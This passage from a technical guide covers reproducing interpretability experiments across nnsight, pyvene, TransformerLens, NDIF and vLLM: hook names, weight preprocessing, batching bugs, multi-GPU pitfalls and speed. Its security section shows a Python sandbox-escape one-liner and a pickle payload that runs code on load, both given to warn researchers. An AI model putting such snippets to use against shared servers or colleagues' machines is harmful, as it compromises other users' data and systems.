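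Parameters that pyvene should be able to save still need checking. According to the bug report *IntervenableModel.save() doesn't save trained model parameters*, `save` left out the model's trained weights when a user had trained part of the model as well as the intervention, for example by adding a classifier at the end. Another method, `save_intervention`, handled them correctly. Authors can find such gaps by loading the saved directory in a fresh session, on a fresh copy of the model, and comparing one output with the original.

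### Access to the model

A researcher with a perfect script still can't rerun an experiment if the model is too big for their computer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which takes a terabyte of GPU memory. The researcher would need many GPUs spread over several machines, and code to split the model between them.

NDIF avoids this problem and is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need an account and either a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. Others can run nnsight on their own hardware or, because the NDIF code is public, set up their own server.

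A rerun on NDIF also depends on the service still hosting the same model. Users can check with `ndif_status()`, but a matching name doesn't guarantee matching weights. According to NNsight's release notes for version 0.5.14, the status functions treat a missing revision as `main`. On Hugging Face, `main` normally refers to the newest version of a model, so the weights can change while the name stays the same. An author can avoid this ambiguity by recording the commit, which identifies one exact version.

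### What protects users on a shared server?

When several people use the same loaded model, one person's experiment could change another's results, and a malicious user might read other people's data or take over the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues discuss this problem when comparing NDIF with Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, which lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. They conclude that Garcon users can't safely share a model, so each needs a separate copy, which is expensive.

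Their case for NDIF rests on three points:

- nnsight adds interventions to a run without permanently changing the model.
- Users work with a copy of the model's parameters rather than the originals.
- Users can access only models that the provider has authorised them to use.

The first two points deal with interference between experiments and offer little protection against malicious code. The graph itself helped protect against such code because a server could inspect every operation before running any of them, and an attacker can do much less with a list of tensor operations than with Python.

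nnsight now sends Python code, so the objection to Garcon applies to it too unless the server has some other protection. NDIF's public documentation gives only a partial answer. The contents list of NDIF's technical guide includes a section called "Python Module Whitelist" under remote execution, which suggests that the server limits the modules a job can import. *The Fabric* explains that many users share preloaded models simultaneously, but not what separates one user's code from another's.

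A list of permitted modules would be a weak defence if it were the only one. This line imports nothing:

```python
().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()
```

It starts from an empty tuple and returns a list of classes already loaded in the Python process, some of which may lead to files or other modules. Python once included two modules for running untrusted code, `rexec` and `Bastion`. According to the Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python*, both had known bugs and workarounds, and Python's developers removed them in version 2.3 rather than give users a false sense of security.

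The Software Sustainability Institute surveys ways for web services to run users' Python code safely. One is RestrictedPython, which allows only a chosen subset of the language. Services can also run each job in a separate process or virtual machine with few permissions, so that code that escapes Python's own limits still can't reach other users. NDIF may isolate jobs this way, but researchers with confidential prompts or unpublished vectors should ask before sending them.

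A shared server is also a reason to include an unpatched run in every session. If its output differs from the unpatched output the author saved earlier, the model or the software has changed, and the patched result may have changed too.

### Opening someone else's file

Colleagues who receive a file face a similar risk on their own computers. cloudpickle produces files in the format of pickle, Python's standard tool for saving objects. A pickle file doesn't only contain data. It can also contain instructions to call functions, which Python follows while loading the file:

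```python
import pickle

class Surprise:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return print, ("This ran during loading",)

data = pickle.dumps(Surprise())
pickle.loads(data)           # This ran during loading
```

Pickle rebuilds the object by calling the function that its `__reduce__` method returns, which here is `print`. An attacker could instead choose a function that deletes files or steals passwords. Loading the file would run that function, even if the colleague never used the object or ran the experiment.

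The risk differs between the four ways of sharing. A notebook also contains code, but opening it doesn't normally run it, so the colleague can read it first. Loading JSON produces only text, numbers and lists, so the graph and pyvene's configuration are safe to open, though running the experiment may still call other code. nnsight's packed code is a pickle file, and pyvene's binary files may be too, since PyTorch's usual saving format is built on pickle.

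nnsight also opens the results it downloads with PyTorch's `torch.load`, which uses pickle. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has by default accepted only tensors and a limited set of other types. This makes it much safer for steering vectors, but some older files won't load unless the user turns the restriction off, and they should do that only for files they trust. Authors can spare colleagues the decision by saving vectors in safetensors, a format that stores tensors and text labels but no code.

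### Does rerunning work in practice?

To measure how often outsiders can reproduce interpretability results from released code, someone would have to choose a sample of papers before trying any of the code. The people or AI agents rerunning the experiments should have had no part in the original work, and they would need to decide in advance how close a new result must be to the original to count as the same.

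The papers on nnsight and pyvene don't show how often an outsider could rerun an experiment with the original authors' files. In their reproducibility statement, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point to public code and documentation, which make a rerun possible but don't show that anyone has succeeded. Wu and colleagues reproduced one published result, from the study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they chose the study themselves and wrote new code for it in their own library.

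Rerunning the same code repeats its mistakes, so even a high success rate would not show that the experiments were done correctly. If the code patches the wrong token, everyone who runs it will get the same number. Someone who writes new code from the paper's description is more likely to notice the error, if the description gives the intended word as well as its index.

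## Does an experiment carry over to another model, library or machine?

Someone who writes new code from a paper's description often changes the setup too, for example by using a newer model, a library they know better or a bigger machine. The experiment carries over only if it still makes the same intervention, and many changes that alter the intervention raise no error.

### Names for one location

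The running example patches the residual stream after block 5. Every library has its own name for that location, and some of the names also work on Llama:

| Library | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, HookedTransformer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | Same |
| TransformerLens, TransformerBridge | `blocks.5.hook_out` | Same |
| nnsight | `model.transformer.h[5].output` | `model.model.layers[5].output` |
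| nnterp, on top of nnsight | `model.layers_output[5]` | Same |
| pyvene, component name | `block_output`, layer 5 | Same |
| pyvene, module path | `transformer.h[5].output` | `model.layers[5].output` |

nnsight uses the names that the model's programmers chose, so the path changes with the model. Users can rename modules when they load a model. nnterp's *NNsight Utils* shows how to do this for four of GPT-2's modules, and two of them are enough to match Llama's path:

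```python
model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2",
    rename={"h": "layers", "transformer": "model"})
```

Block 5 is now at `model.model.layers[5]`, as in Llama, and the old path still works.

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, automates this with renaming rules for each architecture. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that module outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions change the output. These are sanity checks, as Dumas says, and they can miss a wrong rule. In GPT-2 small, the attention layer and the MLP both output 768 numbers per token, so a rule that mixed up their names would pass all three checks.

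A correct name can also refer to something that plays a different part in another model. In GPT-2, the MLP in block 5 reads the residual stream after that block's attention layer has added to it. In GPT-J, the attention layer and the MLP run in parallel. nnterp supports both models, and the same line of code patches `attentions_output[5]` in either, but the patch changes the input to block 5's MLP only in GPT-2.

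### TransformerBridge

HookedTransformer has uniform names because its developers rewrote every supported architecture to fit it. According to TransformerLens's migration guide, each new architecture needed its own reimplementation, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs.

TransformerBridge wraps a model's existing Hugging Face implementation. It connects to that implementation through an architecture adapter, a Python class written for each type of model. According to TransformerLens's *Architecture Adapter Specification*, the adapter must define the model's settings, a mapping from TransformerLens's component names to the model's own parts, and any conversions that reshape the weights. The bridge supports over 9,000 models in more than 50 architecture families, according to TransformerLens.

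TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about old hook names. The migration guide shows `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` working on any bridge, but *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says the old names exist only after the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. An experiment that uses the new names doesn't depend on which is correct.

Translating an old script into the new names still needs care. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the replacement for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which are different activations in HookedTransformer. If the residual stream enters a block as 10 and attention adds 2, `hook_attn_out` is 2 and `hook_resid_mid` is 12. Setting `hook_attn_out` to zero removes the attention layer's contribution, while setting `hook_resid_mid` to zero also removes everything that earlier layers added. Both activations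 have the same shape, so a script that uses the wrong one would run without an error.

### Preprocessed weights

The same name can give different numbers even on the same model. By default, HookedTransformer changes the weights as it loads them, because this makes some analyses simpler. TransformerBridge leaves them alone unless the user turns on compatibility mode, which by default makes four changes:

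| Setting | Change to the weights | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Moves the scale and bias of each normalisation step into the next layer | Normalised values lack the scale and bias |
| `center_writing_weights` | Subtracts the mean from weights that write to the residual stream | The numbers each layer adds sum to zero |
| `center_unembed` | Subtracts the mean from the unembedding | All logits at a position shift by the same amount |
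| `fold_value_biases` | Moves the biases of the value vectors into the attention layer's output bias | Value vectors lack their bias |

When TransformerLens moves a model's value biases, the model's predictions stay the same apart from rounding, but an intervention can have a different effect. For example, to ablate head 8 in GPT-2's first attention layer, the TransformerLens version zeroed the head's value vectors, while the nnsight version zeroed the head's result. These two ablations are equivalent on the original weights, but not after TransformerLens has moved the biases.

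Suppose one number in the head's value vectors is 3 plus a bias of 2 at every token, and the attention layer passes the head's result on unchanged:

| | Original weights | Biases moved |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the hook | 5 | 3 |
| Bias added later | 0 | 2 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Output with the value set to zero | 0 | 2 |

With the biases moved, zeroing the value vectors leaves part of the head's contribution in place.

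Centring can even reverse the direction of an edit. Suppose an MLP outputs (3, 5, 10) and nothing else has written to the residual stream. Centring subtracts the mean, 6, and gives (−3, −1, 4). GPT-2's next normalisation step would have subtracted the mean anyway, so later layers receive the same values. Now a researcher sets the first number to zero:

| | After the edit | After the next step subtracts the mean |
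|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (0, 5, 10) | (−5, 0, 5) |
| Centred weights | (0, −1, 4) | (−1, −2, 3) |

Without the edit, the first number in the last column would be −3. The same line of code lowers it to −5 in one model and raises it to −1 in the other. Centring also affects threshold edits. It reduces the length of the MLP's output from 11.6 to 5.1, so an instruction to zero the output when it is longer than 10 would act only on the original model.

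The running example is safe because it replaces a whole activation with one from the same model, and its metric is a difference between two logits, which doesn't change when both shift equally. But saving a vector under one setting and patching it in under the other can give a wrong result. In the head example, patching the original value of 5 into the model with moved biases gives an output of 7.

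Replacing HookedTransformer with TransformerBridge in an old script also switches the model to the original weights. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour, and passing it `no_processing=True` keeps the original weights but restores the old names. The call changes the model in place, and only reloading undoes it, so vectors saved before the call may no longer match the model.

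Hooks can still differ between architectures in compatibility mode. According to TransformerLens, names such as `hook_attn_in` normally refer to the residual stream before normalisation, but in OLMo 2, which normalises at a different point, they refer to the stream after attention. DeepSeek V3 compresses its keys and values together, so it has no hooks for their separate inputs, which is easier to notice than a hook whose meaning has changed.

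### A version change that affects only some prompts

Older nnsight instructions can also make the wrong edit on a current installation. On the page for version 0.6.2, NDIF zeroes the output of a GPT-2 block like this:

```python
model.transformer.h[0].output[0][:] = 0
```

As noted earlier, GPT-2's blocks now return a plain tensor instead of a tuple, so `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch. NDIF leaves it out on the page for version 0.8.4, but the old line still runs. Plain PyTorch shows the difference:

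```python
hidden = torch.ones(2, 5, 768)      # two prompts, five tokens each

old = (hidden.clone(),)             # a tuple
old[0][:] = 0
old[0].sum(dim=(1, 2))              # [0, 0]

new = hidden.clone()                # a tensor
new[0][:] = 0
new.sum(dim=(1, 2))                 # [0, 3840]
```

With the tuple, the line zeroes both prompts. With the tensor, the second prompt keeps all 3,840 of its ones.

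This mistake is hard to find because the old line still works on one prompt. A researcher might test it on a single sentence, then run it on a batch of 32. If ablating the block lowers the logit difference by 3.2 on every prompt, the batch average should fall by 3.2. But the code ablates only one prompt, so the average falls by 0.1, and the researcher would probably conclude that the block hardly matters.

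The likely cause is a change to the GPT-2 code in Transformers, because nnsight gives the user whatever the module returned. Dumas reports the same change for Llama and Qwen in Transformers 4.54 and says it caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day. NDIF's two pages don't identify the release that changed GPT-2.

Deleting every `[0]` from an old script isn't the answer, because GPT-2's attention layer still returns a tuple. A safer fix is to check the number of axes before the edit:

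```python
hidden = model.transformer.h[0].output[0]
assert hidden.ndim == 3             # prompt, token, dimension
hidden[:] = 0
```

On a current installation, this stops at the second line. nnterp's `layers_output[0]` also solves the problem, since it returns the tensor in either case.

The opposite mistake, running the new code (`.output[:] = 0`) on an old installation, is less dangerous. Python raises an error because tuples don't allow assignment.

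HookedTransformer avoids this kind of failure because it runs its own copy of each architecture. TransformerBridge runs the Hugging Face code, so its adapters have to be updated for such changes. Its users get numbers that match the published model, but are more dependent on the version of Transformers.

### Moving to another library

The best evidence that an experiment can give the same result in two libraries comes from circuit-tracer, a tool for finding which features inside a model affect its answer. It originally ran on TransformerLens, and version 0.3.0, released in January 2026, added nnsight as an alternative. Circuit-tracer's *Releases* (2026) describe the two as behaving identically, and the developers added tests to check that both produce the same results.

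For a new model, users still have to fill in a mapping, similar to TransformerBridge's adapters, that specifies where nnsight can find the parts circuit-tracer needs.

These tests compare the two versions, so they can't find a mistake that both contain. Six days later, version 0.3.1 fixed two bugs in how circuit-tracer calculated the part of a model's behaviour that its features don't explain. One bug made that part look too large in some graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. The release notes don't link either bug to one of the two libraries.

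pyvene can use nnsight more directly. According to pyvene's *NDIF Integration*, a user can load a model with nnsight and wrap it in pyvene:

```python
gpt2 = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2", device_map="cpu")

settings = {
    "intervention": pv.CollectIntervention(),
    "component": "transformer.h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input"}
collector = pv.build_intervenable_model(
    settings, model=gpt2, remote=False)
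```

Even here, a user may need to edit the location. In Wu's tutorial, the same activation is at `h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input` because the helper loads GPT-2 without the outer layer that contains the unembedding.

Setting `remote=True` is meant to run the experiment on NDIF's servers, but the documentation says this is still under construction. pyvene's latest release also came out less than a month before nnsight previewed its switch from graphs to captured code, so the released integration was probably built for the old design. It is worth testing the integration on a small model before relying on it.

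In most cases, the researcher has to rewrite the experiment by hand. They can then run both versions on the same prompts and compare them in this order:

1. Compare the token IDs. A difference often means that only one library added a start-of-text token.
2. Compare the logit difference without any intervention. If the tokens match but this doesn't, the weights, number format or attention code may differ.
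3. Compare the activation at the chosen location. If only this differs, the cause may be preprocessing, or one version may be reading the wrong module.
4. Compare the logit difference after the intervention. A new disagreement here points to the edit itself.

TransformerLens's developers use a similar method. They test GPT-2 on a plain bridge, on a bridge in full compatibility mode, and on a bridge with the old names but the original weights. The third test helps them tell a mistake in weight processing from one in the forward pass.

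### Moving to another machine

nnsight users can send a trace to NDIF by adding `remote=True`. The code stays the same, but a large model may be spread over several GPUs. In the original design, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, every GPU received the whole intervention graph but held only a slice of the model's weights. This is tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers between GPUs.

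Splitting a layer across GPUs can change which neurons an index refers to. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP, so each of four GPUs would hold 3,584. If every GPU edited neuron 394 in its own piece, the experiment would change neurons 394, 3978, 7562 and 11146 of the full layer.

The head ablation would fail differently, by ablating nothing and raising no error. GPT-2 small has twelve heads, so each of four GPUs would hold three heads, or 192 numbers per token. The ablation zeroes the slice `512:576`, which lies past those 192 numbers, and Python treats such a slice as empty.

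Steering can also go wrong when several GPUs share an MLP. Each GPU computes part of every output number, and the GPUs then add their parts together. If each of four GPUs added 0.5 before this step, the output would increase by 2 instead of 0.5. After the addition, every GPU holds the same complete vector, so all four have to make the same edit.

The library or server can prevent these mistakes by joining the pieces before the user's code runs and splitting the result afterwards. Edits to the residual stream are easier because each GPU already has a complete copy of it.

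#### vLLM

vLLM is a program for running language models quickly. It has its own implementation of each architecture, and nnsight can run on top of it. The nnsight script needs some changes, though. The user loads the model with a different class, and NDIF's example reads the logits from `model.logits.output`.

A module with the same name can also return a different type of value in another library. GPT-2's `c_proj` returns a tensor in Transformers, but in vLLM's code it returns a pair whose first item is the tensor, so an edit to its output there needs a `[0]`.

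The arrangement of the tokens changes too. Transformers pads prompts to the same length and gives each one its own row. vLLM places the tokens of all prompts one after another and records where each prompt starts. For prompts of five and seven tokens, the residual stream in GPT-2 small has these shapes:

| | Shape | Last tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers, padded on the left | 2 × 7 × 768 | Index 6 in each row |
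| vLLM | 12 × 768 | Indices 4 and 11 |

In Transformers, `hidden[:, -1] = 0` zeroes the last token of each prompt, but in vLLM the same line zeroes the last of the 768 dimensions at every token. A researcher moving an experiment to vLLM should print the shape of every activation before editing it.

*vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 post, introduces a vLLM plugin of the same name that uses vLLM's record of the prompt boundaries to steer only the tokens in the intended request. The plugin applies the steering vector on every GPU that shares a layer, but saves activations from only one, because the others hold identical copies.

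### Speed

Speed is often the reason for changing library or machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four libraries on a computer with four H100 GPUs, using one batch of 32 prompts. baukit is an earlier library by David Bau. These are some of their results, in seconds:

| Library | Load GPT2-XL | Load Llama-3.1-8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
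| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

The paper reports that the libraries perform similarly, with one exception: TransformerLens takes about three times as long to load a model. But in the table, TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT2-XL. All four libraries patched Llama and Gemma-7B at about the same speed.

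These results are now mainly of historical interest. The paper gives TransformerLens's weight processing as the probable cause of the slow loading, and TransformerBridge skips that processing by default. nnsight has also replaced the graph design that was tested.

They then compared running nnsight locally with running it on NDIF, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Remote patching added a roughly constant communication delay, but became faster overall than local patching at about 3 billion parameters. NDIF also saved almost all the loading time because its models were already in memory. On a busy server, waiting for other jobs could cancel out the advantage for all but the largest models.

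*vLLM-Lens* has newer measurements of a different task. Its authors generated 1,000 responses with OPT-30B on one GPU and saved one layer's residual stream at every token. Their plugin was this many times faster than the alternatives:

| Alternative | Speed advantage of vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Transformers with hooks | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

The two sets of results don't conflict. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed patching on a single batch, while this test involved generating a lot of text, which vLLM does best. The plugin's developers also ran the test on the computer cluster for which they had optimised the plugin, which they acknowledge may favour it.

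The figure for nnsight is probably out of date. In the authors' provisional test, a development version of nnsight matched the plugin's speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. nnsight has since reached version 0.8.4.

The plugin can also handle much larger models. On four machines with four H100s each, it took under four and a half minutes to test three lie detectors on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. But it works only on the residual stream, so it could run the steering example, but ablating head 8 would require additional hooks.
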